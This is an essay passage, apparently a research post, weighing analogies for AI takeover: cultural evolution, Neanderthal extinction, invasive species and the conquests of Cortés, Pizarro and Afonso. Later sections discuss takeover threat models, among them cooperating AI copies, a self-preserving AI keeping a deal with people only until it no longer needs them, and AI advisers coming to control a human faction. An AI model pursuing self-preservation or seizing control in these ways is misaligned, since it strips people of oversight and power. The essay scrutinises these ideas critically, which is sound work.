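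Critics dispute both the facts and the model. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of the archaeology which concluded that Tasmanians did stop making simple bone tools, but later made more complex canoes, clothes and stone tools. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses the suggestion that the model's result depends on two strong assumptions: that exceptional skill is fairly common, and that learners nearly always copy the most skilled. Adding 1 to α/β multiplies the critical population by 2.7, and nobody can measure α or β for people who died thousands of years ago, so the model could fit almost any island.

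Evidence from other societies gives more support to a link between population size and technology. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. This is only a correlation, and because better tools also feed more people, they could partly explain the larger populations.

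Experiments avoid that problem, but they disagree. Fay and colleagues had 543 students make paper planes in chains of eight "generations". Each student in a chain first studied the planes of one, two or four people from the generation before. Others worked alone and made eight planes each. If numbers help, the students who saw four planes should have gained the most. Between the first generation and the last, flight distance changed as follows:

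- working alone: 1.38 meters farther
- one plane to study: 1.21 meters farther
- two planes: 0.22 meters farther, which could be chance
- four planes: 0.23 meters shorter, which could also be chance

The students who saw four planes had better models available, but they copied them less accurately, probably because they couldn't keep so much in mind at once. In earlier experiments in which larger groups did better, people could see which model had scored highest and study only that one. So this experiment doesn't refute the cultural account, which always required selective copying. It does count against the simple version in which more people automatically means more progress. (Eight generations of undergraduates folding paper is also a long way from 10,000 years on an island.)

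### Culture needs brains too

An obvious objection is that culture itself requires unusual minds. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with people, and still almost never solved a problem by copying the person who had just solved it. Amundsen learned in two winters what no other animal could have learned in a lifetime. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, which favors the cultural explanation, partly agrees. It gives individual intelligence a key role, because somebody has to invent, choose and teach. Modest intelligence, applied by many people over generations, can then produce things that no genius could have invented alone.

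Culture may have improved brains in turn. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) gave problems to zoo orangutans from two closely related species, Sumatran and Bornean. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild and so have more chances to learn from each other, solved them better. This fits the idea that learning from others favors better brains, but it is one comparison between two species that also differ in other ways.

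The two accounts lead to different predictions about what people understand. If individuals reasoned their way to good techniques and then shared them, people who use a technique should usually know why it works. If techniques improved through generations of copying, people often won't know. The evidence here favors culture. In Fiji, women avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give other reasons for it. Children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy even the visibly useless steps, while chimpanzees skip them. Skipping them is smarter for a single box, but a child who copies everything will also learn steps whose purpose nobody can see, such as the long soaking that removes the cyanide from bitter manioc.

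These examples are mostly traditional practices. Physicists built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 from a theory of how it would work, with no earlier reactor to copy. Pinker's account fits that case better, although the physicists had learned nearly all of the theory from other people.

I would therefore keep only a weaker form of the second species argument's premise. Human brains were necessary for dominance, because no other animal can do this kind of learning, but they weren't sufficient, since people had them for a very long time before they dominated much. The difference between a forager of 100,000 years ago and someone alive today is almost entirely what other people found out in between, and developers now train AI systems on that knowledge.

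### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a harder test of whether intelligence made humans dominant, because their brains were about as large as ours. They made sophisticated tools, decorated their bodies and may have made art, according to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, as *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe. If slightly better minds were enough for *Homo sapiens* to displace them, their disappearance would be the closest precedent on record for an AI takeover.

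*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the proposed explanations into four groups: population size and chance, the environment, competition, and interbreeding. They don't exclude one another.

Several models account for the Neanderthals' extinction without assuming that modern humans were superior. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and a colleague simulated the two species with neither having an advantage, while modern humans kept arriving. Neanderthals usually died out within 12,000 years, according to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017). The model assumes that one species must die out, however, so it can explain which one did but not why both couldn't survive. A 2019 simulation also left out competition and found that small numbers, inbreeding and bad luck could have been enough to cause the extinction, as Offord reports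 in *Homo sapiens Might Not Be Responsible for Neanderthal Demise*.

The newest model, published in November 2026 by Marco Vidal-Cordasco of the University of Cantabria and two colleagues, gives a different result. It simulates Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, using climate data and estimates of how much prey each region could support. Climate often eliminated Neanderthals from a region, but Discover's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction* reports that they went completely extinct in less than 2% of the runs that tested climate alone. The risk rose sharply when the model included large and growing populations of *Homo sapiens*, who occupied land that Neanderthals would otherwise have resettled after a cold spell. This left the remaining Neanderthal bands cut off from each other. Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales*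 (2026) adds that this could happen without better technology or fighting. Bands that stayed in contact with others survived longer.

*What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) gives figures that imply Neanderthals died out in at least 82% of runs. That share depends on how many scenarios with large human populations the researchers chose to include, so it isn't the probability that humans caused the extinction.

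Ancient DNA complicates the part about isolation. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict:

- Mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mothers to children, suggests that nearly all late European Neanderthals came from a single lineage that survived in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. Live Science's *Major disruption in Neanderthal history* quotes one of the researchers as saying that their low diversity may have made them more vulnerable.
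- Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, studied DNA from 27 remains, mostly from Belgium. They found a diverse and well-connected population with almost no mating between close relatives. "This population in Belgium and France does not seem to be dying out," one of them told Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*.

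Both could be true, since a population can pass through a bottleneck and still avoid inbreeding 20,000 years later. But the Belgian result makes it hard to argue that every Neanderthal population was doomed before modern humans arrived.

Neanderthals didn't exactly die out, since most people alive today carry a little of their DNA. UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate* describes Princeton research that found at least three waves of interbreeding and estimated a breeding population of only about 2,400 Neanderthals. A population that small could partly disappear into a larger one, so on this view modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals more than they defeated them.

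No one has shown that intelligence accounts for much of this. In models, population size and contact between groups can produce the same outcome without superior intelligence. But that doesn't rule out superior intelligence, and it doesn't explain why *Homo sapiens* had larger and better connected populations in the first place. The reason might be better language or planning, or a warmer homeland with more food. *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties* (Sahlins, 2026) looks at how theories of Neanderthal extinction tend to reflect the fears of their own time. The story that a slightly cleverer rival replaced the Neanderthals fits current fears rather well, which seems to me a good reason to be suspicious of it.

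### The large mammals

Mammoths, giant ground sloths and marsupials the size of a rhinoceros died out within the last 50,000 years or so. Counts differ, but Africa lost roughly a fifth of its genera of mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms (a genus is a group of closely related species). Northern Eurasia lost about a third, North America about 70%, South America about 80% and Australia nearly 90%.

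The pattern of extinctions suggests that people were the main cause. Losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside hominins for millions of years, and heaviest where the first humans to arrive were already skilled hunters. Most of the animals that died out had survived earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. The most persuasive evidence comes from islands. Mammoths on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, outlived those on the mainland by thousands of years. Ground sloths in the Caribbean also outlived their mainland relatives by thousands of years, and disappeared only around the time people arrived. In New Zealand, the giant flightless birds called moa died out within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival, while the climate changed little.

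The case that climate caused the extinctions is strongest in Eurasia, where species disappeared at different times and often as their habitat shrank. In North America, people spread during the abrupt warming and cooling at the end of the last ice age, so the effects of humans and climate are hard to separate. In Australia, the dates are too poor to settle much. I think humans were the main cause in most places, and that climate made some species easier for them to wipe out.

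Intelligence explains less of this than one might expect. The hunters had the same kind of brains on every continent, but the losses ranged from a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, probably because some animals had less experience with humans. The loss of large prey may even have been partly a cause of human intelligence. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes a hypothesis that large prey grew scarcer throughout the ice ages, which forced hominins to become cleverer and more cooperative.

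To wipe out large mammals, hunters needed spears, fire and teamwork, which they owed to culture and to brains capable of it. They didn't need a plan, because large mammals breed so slowly that a little extra killing is enough. A population of a million that shrinks by 0.5% a year is gone in about 2,800 years, and a hunter who lived to 50 would have seen the herds shrink by only about a fifth. The people who wiped out the mammoths may therefore never have known they were doing it.

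## Whether intelligence explains the spread of other species

If the most intelligent species generally gains control, this pattern should appear at least faintly among non-human species, which have been displacing each other for billions of years. AI Impacts lists the objection that the pattern doesn't appear. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, for example, but it isn't clear that they dominate moths in any sense.

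Moths are an easy example, though, because they compete with elephants for almost nothing. Elephants and ants sometimes do conflict. In East Africa, ants live in the hollow thorns of whistling thorn acacias and swarm over any animal that bites a branch. This usually keeps elephants from eating the trees, even though an elephant has at least a million times as many neurons as an ant. In 2010 the ecologists Jacob Goheen and Todd Palmer reported that when they removed the ants, elephants damaged trees they would otherwise have left alone.

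So greater intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance. Defenders of the second species argument can reply that it does only above some threshold, such as the ability to build up culture, which only humans have crossed. That may be right, but it again leaves humans as the only evidence that intelligence brings dominance.

### Who is winning depends on the measure

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) uses hundreds of earlier studies to estimate how much carbon each major group of living things contains. Plants contain about 450 billion metric tons out of a total of 550 billion. Bacteria contain about 70 billion, though that figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. All animals together contain about 2 billion. Humans contain 0.06 billion, or about 0.01% of the total, and Antarctic krill and termites each contain almost as much, at about 0.05 billion. A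 later census by body size, *The sizes of life*, also finds that most living mass is in microbes and large plants.

Humans rank much higher among mammals. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates the live weight of all humans at 390 million tons and of all wild land mammals at about 22 million. Critics used a different method and got 55 million tons for just 158 wild species. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that about 85% of this comes from ten species, and that the method implies unreasonably large populations. Even if the critics are right, humans weigh about seven times as much as those 158 species combined.

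| Measure | Leader | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Living mass, all groups | Plants, 450 billion tons of carbon | 0.06 billion tons of carbon |
| Living mass, single mammal species | Cattle, 420 million tons | 390 million tons |
| Range | Bacteria, which also live deep underground | Nearly every habitat on land |
| Time in existence | Cyanobacteria, at least 2.7 billion years | About 300,000 years |
| Mass times distance moved, land animals | Humans | More than all other land animals combined |

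The last row comes from *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, which also estimates that passenger cars account for about as much movement as all life on Earth.

Total mass is a poor guide to dominance. Cattle outweigh every other mammal species because people breed them for meat and milk, which cattle don't control. Ranking by mass could also put moths above elephants, which makes little sense. Elephants contain about 0.3 million tons of carbon, and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) contain about 200 million. If moths made up just 1% of the arthropod total, they would outweigh elephants nearly seven times over.

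A species' effect on others is the measure closest to dominance, and by that measure humans are far ahead of any other animal. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals have about a seventh of the mass they had before the large-mammal extinctions, and that plants have about half the mass they had before civilization. The estimate of past mammal mass is very rough, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who repeat it ignore the uncertainty. If there used to be more large herbivores than the estimate assumes, people have reduced the mass of wild land mammals by more than a factor of seven.

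### How invasions work

Biologists can watch one species displace another when people carry plants and animals to new places. An invasion has four stages:

1. **Transport:** people move a species beyond its native range, on purpose or by accident.
2. **Establishment:** the species escapes or people release it, and it forms a population that sustains itself.
3. **Spread:** the population expands well beyond where it started.
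4. **Harm:** the species damages native wildlife, crops, health or property.

Most imported species fail to spread. Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter estimated in 1996 that about one imported species in ten appears in the wild, one in ten of those becomes established, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Under this "tens rule", about one imported species in 1,000 becomes a pest. They used "ten" loosely, to mean anything from 5% to 20% at each step.

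Later data didn't fit the tens rule. In 2005, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer studied freshwater fish, birds and mammals that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species became established, and about half of those spread. At those rates, about 25 of every 100 introduced species would spread, whereas the tens rule predicts one pest. Spreading isn't the same as being a pest, but that difference doesn't explain a gap this big. In 2018, Jeschke and Petr Pyšek proposed replacing the rule with rates of about 50% per step for vertebrates and 25% for other organisms. Those rates may be too high, because most failed introductions go unrecorded.

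The tens rule is more accurate at the last stage. In 2023 IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research, counted more than 37,000 alien species that people have established around the world and found evidence that more than 3,500 of them cause harm. That is a little under 10%, although the count leaves out harm that nobody has studied. The share ranges from 6% for plants to 22% for invertebrates.

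Only a minority of introduced species become harmful, but according to IPBES, invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only driver in 16%. They cost more than $423 billion in 2019. An invasion can therefore be unlikely at the start and still be disastrous if it succeeds, and the odds of success depend heavily on which stage one counts from.

### Do bigger brains help?

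If intelligence helps animals cope with new places, bigger-brained species should do better after people release them. Sol, Duncan and colleagues tested this in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), using 645 releases of 195 bird species. They compared how large each species' brain was for its body weight. They also accounted for the effort put into each introduction, since larger releases are more likely to succeed, and for similarities between related species.

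Birds with relatively larger brains were more likely to establish themselves when introduced to new environments. This seemed to be because they were more innovative, for instance in finding new foods, and not because of some side effect of having a large brain. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* reported the same tendency in more than 400 introductions of mammals. The result held after allowing for introduction effort and how many kinds of habitat a species uses.

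This is decent evidence that intelligence helps, but it doesn't show that it helps much. With hundreds of releases, even a modest advantage can be statistically clear. Evidence from other animals is mixed:

- **Amphibians and reptiles:** *Smart Moves* found that bigger-brained species did better in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food is scarce there and brains use a lot of energy.
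- **Fish:** Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports an analysis of 39 introduced species by John Drake. Parental care and the number of young mattered, but brain size didn't.
- **Parrots in the United States:** *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no evidence that brain size mattered (p = 0.341). The only significant factor was how long ago the species first arrived. The researchers call their model cursory.
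- **Birds in cities:** *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* linked brain size to which birds have moved into cities, along with how much individuals differ in their fear of people.

Evidence from birds that reached islands without human help challenges Sol's result. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* found no difference in relative brain size between the ancestors of birds that colonized islands and the ancestors of birds that didn't. Island birds do have relatively large brains, but these mostly evolved after arrival. Among 40 species of crows and ravens, brain size also didn't predict the ability to colonize islands, according to *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island animals.

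I think these results can mostly be reconciled. A bird that colonizes an island on its own first has to cross the sea, which depends on wings, weather and luck. Birds released by people skip that step, so whatever helps them survive afterward is easier to detect. Studies of a single group, such as parrots or crows, also compare species that are all fairly clever, so their brain sizes differ less and any effect of brain size is harder to detect.

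But even if Sol and colleagues are right, their result concerns establishment, which is only the second stage. A flock of parrots breeding in Florida has coped with a new environment without taking control of anything. The second species argument requires intelligence to help a species displace others, and the tests of brain size don't measure that.

### Winning without brains

Some of the most successful invaders have very little intelligence. Argentine ants have spread from South America to every other continent except Antarctica, mostly in cargo. In California they have driven out most native ants wherever they have settled. They aren't especially good fighters individually, but in their new range, ants from different nests mostly treat each other as nestmates, so they don't lose workers fighting each other. In 2002 researchers described one such "supercolony" stretching about 6,000 kilometers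 from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain.

A colony of these ants rarely advances more than about 150 meters a year on foot. They owe their range to human shipping, so their success depended partly on human intelligence, but they didn't need any of their own. Their main advantage once they arrive is that huge numbers of them cooperate. This seems to me a more worrying precedent than it first appears. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI could run as many copies of itself as its computing resources allow. If those copies cooperated, which is a separate question, they might have the ants' advantage even if no single copy were much cleverer than a person.

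Cyanobacteria, which have no neurons, changed the planet more than any animal has. They use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste, and by about 2.4 billion years ago oxygen had begun to build up in the air. It was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive, which died or survived only in places it didn't reach, such as deep mud. People sometimes call this the first mass extinction, but microbes leave so few fossils that nobody knows how many kinds disappeared.

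Mammals are a better test, because they eventually became the most intelligent animals on land. They lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years and mostly stayed small. An asteroid struck 66 million years ago, and Klotz cites estimates that about 76% of species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. The mammals that survived tended to be small and to live in burrows or partly in water, and none of the research he reviews lists intelligence among the traits that helped.

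Mammals took over because something else had wiped out the dinosaurs, and they filled the vacant habitats before their relative brain size increased. In 2022, Ornella Bertrand and colleagues used scans of fossil skulls to show that mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains for about the first ten million years after the extinction, so their relative brain size fell. It rose later, once those habitats had filled up and competition had presumably become tougher.

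### Is AI more like an invader than a predator?

When an invasive species has big advantages over a native species that lives the same way, the native tends to end up with a smaller role, if it survives at all. Bengio and colleagues use this pattern to answer the argument that humans and superintelligent AI might reach a stable balance, since different species often benefit each other and even predators depend on their prey for food. They reply that predators and prey live in different ways, whereas developers design AI to do what people do.

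Since people brought gray squirrels to Britain from North America in the 1870s, they have replaced native red squirrels across most of England and Wales. Gray squirrels eat much of the same food as reds and carry a virus that kills reds but rarely harms grays.

The wider record of invasions fits less well, because competition from invaders rarely drives native species extinct. More than 2,000 introduced plant species grow wild in New Zealand, about as many as the native ones, but only a handful of native plants have gone extinct. The invaders that cause the most extinctions are usually predators, such as rats and cats on islands, so it seems odd to treat predators as the reassuring case.

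A stronger species is more likely to wipe out a weaker one that it doesn't depend on. The brown tree snake reached Guam around 1950 and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. It didn't starve as the birds disappeared, because it could also eat lizards. A predator with other food has no reason to stop, and a competitor doesn't depend on its rival at all. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues think that an AI trying to preserve itself might make a deal with people while it still needed them, but that the deal would probably last only until it could manage without them.

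People often introduce invasive species deliberately, which is another advantage of the comparison. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads to control beetles in sugar cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles, spread across the north of the country, and poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them. Nothing in the story of humans and gorillas is as close to building an AI for one purpose and getting something else. Unlike an AI, though, the toad was not designed, so this comparison has the same gap as the one with gorillas.

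These examples support only the claim that a newcomer with an advantage can displace those already there without meaning to. They are not evidence that intelligence leads to dominance. Bengio and colleagues still need separate reasons to think that AI would have such an advantage and would pursue goals of its own.

### Has intelligence proved its worth?

Klotz also argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be a good survival strategy. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years and sharks for over 400 million, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for 300,000 years and already has nuclear weapons. A trait can also help individuals but endanger their species. Klotz cites evidence that bigger-brained birds die less often, but that bigger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young.

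Klotz's comparison of ages isn't fair, though, because horseshoe crabs and sharks are whole groups of species, many of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, but mammals as a group have existed for more than 200 million. Klotz concedes that his examples suffer from survivorship bias, since they leave out the unintelligent lineages that died out early.

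Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only strategy that threatens the species that has it, because every major ability it brings can also do harm. Other animals can ruin themselves locally. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St. Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they needed to survive the winter. Three years later 42 were left, and eventually they all died. Reindeer elsewhere were unaffected, so Klotz could reply that only humans can do this to their whole species at once.

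He reaches an unusual conclusion about AI, that even a well-aligned general AI would be dangerous because it could change the world faster than it could predict the results. This is a reason for caution, but it has little to do with whether AI could take over. A species can dominate others without lasting long, and mammoths are extinct whether or not humans survive the next thousand years.

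## Small groups that conquered large societies

People have also displaced each other, and unlike the cases of ants and squirrels, these conquests have written accounts of how they happened. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that AI could take over with only a modest advantage. It responds to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined.

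### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés reached the city in November, took the emperor Montezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months. In the spring, the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left in the city massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and its people rose against them. The Spaniards fought their way out on June 30, 1520, with heavy losses, and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They returned with a huge allied army, which took Tenochtitlan in August 1521.

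Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men. The emperor Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. When he agreed to meet the Spaniards, they ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. Pizarro gave orders through him for some months, then had him killed and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local forces. In 1536 the Spaniards' puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The last Inca refuge held out until 1572.

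Afonso de Albuquerque fought for Portugal, a tiny country whose ships had first reached the Indian Ocean in 1498. He aimed to seize the ports that controlled the ocean's trade. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510 and Malacca, near modern Singapore, in 1511. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents had gunpowder, and sometimes more cannons than he did. Local allies were crucial to him too. A Hindu privateer named Timoji urged him to attack Goa and fought beside him there, and Chinese merchants lent him boats at Malacca. Unlike the Spaniards, he captured harbors and forts but did not overthrow the empires behind them.

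### Was the advantage really modest?

Kokotajlo thinks that better technology only partly explains these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then gone home. He thinks the conquerors also had an advantage in "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which he attributes to experience. The Spanish had already fought their way through the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for generations, while their opponents had never met anyone like them.

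Kokotajlo wrote the essay after reading little more than Wikipedia. To check it, he published predictions before reading a long nineteenth-century history by William Prescott, then scored them in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. His explanation that the conquistadors had more relevant experience held up well. Pizarro had questioned Cortés in person before he sailed, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. There was less support for the explanation that the conquistadors were more cunning. Kokotajlo had put 65% on finding that the Aztecs were worse at diplomacy, and he marked the result "unclear". The Aztecs had gathered excellent intelligence about Cortés from the moment he arrived.

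He ranked the Spaniards' technologies in order of importance as horses, steel armor, steel weapons, guns and ships, though he thought ships might belong higher. Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, and a shipbuilder in Cortés's army built a small fleet to attack it. Some military historians think these advantages were enormous. Horses, steel and pikes were ancient in Europe and Asia, but nobody in the Americas had ever fought against them. If those historians are right, the two American cases are little evidence of what a modest advantage can do, which leaves only Afonso's.

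### How much of the work disease did

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Europeans brought smallpox and other diseases that many of them had been exposed to as children but Native Americans had never encountered. Barnett argued that these diseases wrecked the native empires, and that weapons and strategy mattered little by comparison. He pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, even though many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs. Africans had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. He thought any lesson AI researchers drew from the Americas should be about engineered pandemics.

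Kokotajlo's two main replies were that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and that even a terrible epidemic would have left the American societies far stronger on paper. For example, 500 soldiers facing a society of five million are outnumbered 10,000 to one. If disease killed 90% of that society, the soldiers would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one, and their victory would be almost as surprising.

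This calculation is right only if a society that loses 90% of its people becomes a society a tenth the size that otherwise works as before. Barnett thought it would hardly be a society at all. A simple way to express the dispute is

effective strength = number of people × the share of their strength that leaders can still direct

Kokotajlo holds the second factor fixed. If it fell too, to a hundredth of its former level, because commanders were dead, fields were untended and provinces had stopped obeying, effective strength would be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of what it was. The odds would drop from 10,000-to-1 to 10-to-1, and soldiers with horses and armor might well win at those odds.

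Smallpox shows how the two factors can interact. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) cites figures from an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99. Of 421 infected people who accepted nursing, 24 (6%) died. In a smaller settlement that refused it, the death rate was 74%. The groups chose whether to accept nursing, so it may not explain the whole difference, but patients who can't fetch water or food clearly need someone to do it for them. In Mexico in 1520, adults and children fell ill at the same time, and many houses had nobody well enough to care for the others.

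Both men's 90% figure describes a much longer decline, over several generations of repeated epidemics, war and forced labor, not that epidemic alone. Another historian, Francis Brooks, had argued that the outbreak of 1520 was as mild as smallpox then was in Europe. McCaa began with some sympathy for this view, but after comparing Spanish accounts with those in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, he concluded that the disease killed less than half of the people, but several times the share it killed in Europe. If it killed a third, the example's odds of 10,000 to one fall only to about 6,700 to one.

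The timing of the smallpox epidemic in Mexico also counts against Barnett. The disease arrived in April or May 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. By then Cortés had already entered the city, ruled it through a hostage, lost it and found shelter in Tlaxcala, so disease can't explain any of those events.

Smallpox did help the Spaniards after Montezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, drove them out. Cuitlahuac died of the disease after 80 days in power. New Aztec rulers normally raided subject towns to establish their authority, but his young successor had no time to do so before Cortés began winning those towns over. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, recalled entering the city of Texcoco unopposed partly because its warriors were still too weak from the disease to fight.

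Kokotajlo points out that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, but the epidemic may still have given Cortés an advantage. In a letter of 1522, Cortés wrote that many chiefs were dying and that their people wanted him to choose the successors. He had every reason to exaggerate this, but if it is even partly true, an epidemic that killed leaders on both sides let him choose their replacements.

PBS's *How Smallpox Devastated the Aztecs* says that smallpox killed 40% of Tenochtitlan's population in a year and that Cortés couldn't have won without it. But it describes his force as "perhaps a thousand Spaniards and indigenous allies", which leaves out most of his army. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo estimated that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease, and possibly more than 50%. This range is wide enough that disease could still have been decisive.

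Smallpox's role in the conquest of Peru is less certain. In the traditional account, which PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* follows, smallpox reached the camp of the emperor Huayna Capac in 1528 and killed him, and his sons then fought over the throne. If so, disease caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions whether smallpox killed him. In 2026 geneticists recovered the virus from two Inca mummies in northern Chile, the first direct evidence of it among the Inca. According to Archaeology's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came from Europe* (2026), the mummies date to between 1492 and 1631, so the two people could have died well before Pizarro arrived or a century after. A bioarchaeologist quoted in CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* says researchers still debate when smallpox arrived, how far it spread and how severe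 it was.

In response to critics, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. He thinks one of them, Charles Mann's *1493*, exaggerates the role of disease. I think the caveat is worth keeping for Mexico and Peru. Afonso didn't need an epidemic, but he also conquered the least.

### The armies were mostly local

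By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors at the final siege of Tenochtitlan, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. His army could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the size of the Aztec force to more than twice its size. Spaniards made up about 1% of his army.

The historian Matthew Restall calls it a myth that a handful of Spaniards toppled the empire. Publishers Weekly's review of his best-known book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, summarizes his view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war among native peoples. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024) reviews eight books on the conquests and finds that historians have largely moved toward this view. They think the question of how a small group of Spaniards beat huge armies is misleading, and they trace it to conquistadors' boasts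 and to Prescott. This weakens Kokotajlo's check on his own essay, because he checked it against Prescott.

Kokotajlo gives alliances much of the credit for the conquest and never claimed that 500 men did it alone. An army of 100,000, including allies, can plainly take a city, so the harder thing to explain is how 1% of that army ended up ruling the other 99%.

Carballo (2021) explains in *Native conquistadors* that a dominant city in central Mexico usually taxed the places it defeated and left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans expected something similar from the Spaniards and had no reason to foresee direct rule from overseas. They got partial self-government for the rest of the century in return for supplying soldiers for further conquests. Epidemics kept shrinking the allied populations while more Spaniards arrived by ship. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya joined the Spaniards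 against their neighbors, then rebelled against them twice without success.

### The expeditions that failed

Anyone can make conquest look easy by choosing three conquerors. Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked. He had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, predicted that a third case would exist, and found one. He also says that the conquistadors didn't have many failures for each success. That is hard to accept, because expeditions with similar weapons and experience failed often:

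| Expedition | Europeans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 | The Maya killed about half; he died of his wounds |
| Afonso, Aden, 1513 | Over 1,000 | The scaling ladders broke and the city held |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 | Four survived |
| Alvarado, Quito, 1534–35 | About 500 | Many of his party froze in the Andes; rival Spaniards had got there first |
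| De Soto, North America, 1539–43 | Over 600 | About half died; no conquest |

Pánfilo de Narváez had led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, and Pedro de Alvarado had been Cortés's deputy, so both had experience. In his third case, Kokotajlo says that Afonso completed his plan by 1513, but after their defeat at Aden the Portuguese couldn't close the Red Sea, and spices continued to reach Egypt through it. In 1521 a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Guangzhou.

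Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and a single real case proves that. Estimating how likely they are requires counting failures too. Three successes in ten attempts would be a 30% rate, but three in sixty would be 5%. We can't calculate the rate from the table, because its cases were also chosen for their outcomes. A fair sample would include every expedition below some size that set out with better weapons against a much larger society, including obscure expeditions and those from outside Europe. Whoever compiled it would need to define success in advance, for instance as still ruling 20 years later, and record whether each expedition had allies or arrived during an epidemic. Even then, the cases wouldn't be independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés.

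Such a sample might show that the kind of society mattered more than its size. A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* notes that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who were divided into many small states. The Spaniards did not conquer the last of these states until 1697. The Aztec and Inca empires each had resentful subjects whom the Spaniards could recruit and a single ruler whose capture paralyzed everyone else, so their size may have helped make them vulnerable.

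### What carries over to AI

Counting people, soldiers or money on each side is a poor way to predict who will win. An AI wouldn't have to outfight humanity if it could join an existing human conflict, as Cortés did. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which one human faction takes advice from AI systems and wins, without needing any miraculous new weapon. The advisers end up in charge because the people who obey them put down the people who don't. The faction would resemble the Tlaxcalans, who had sensible reasons for each step they took.

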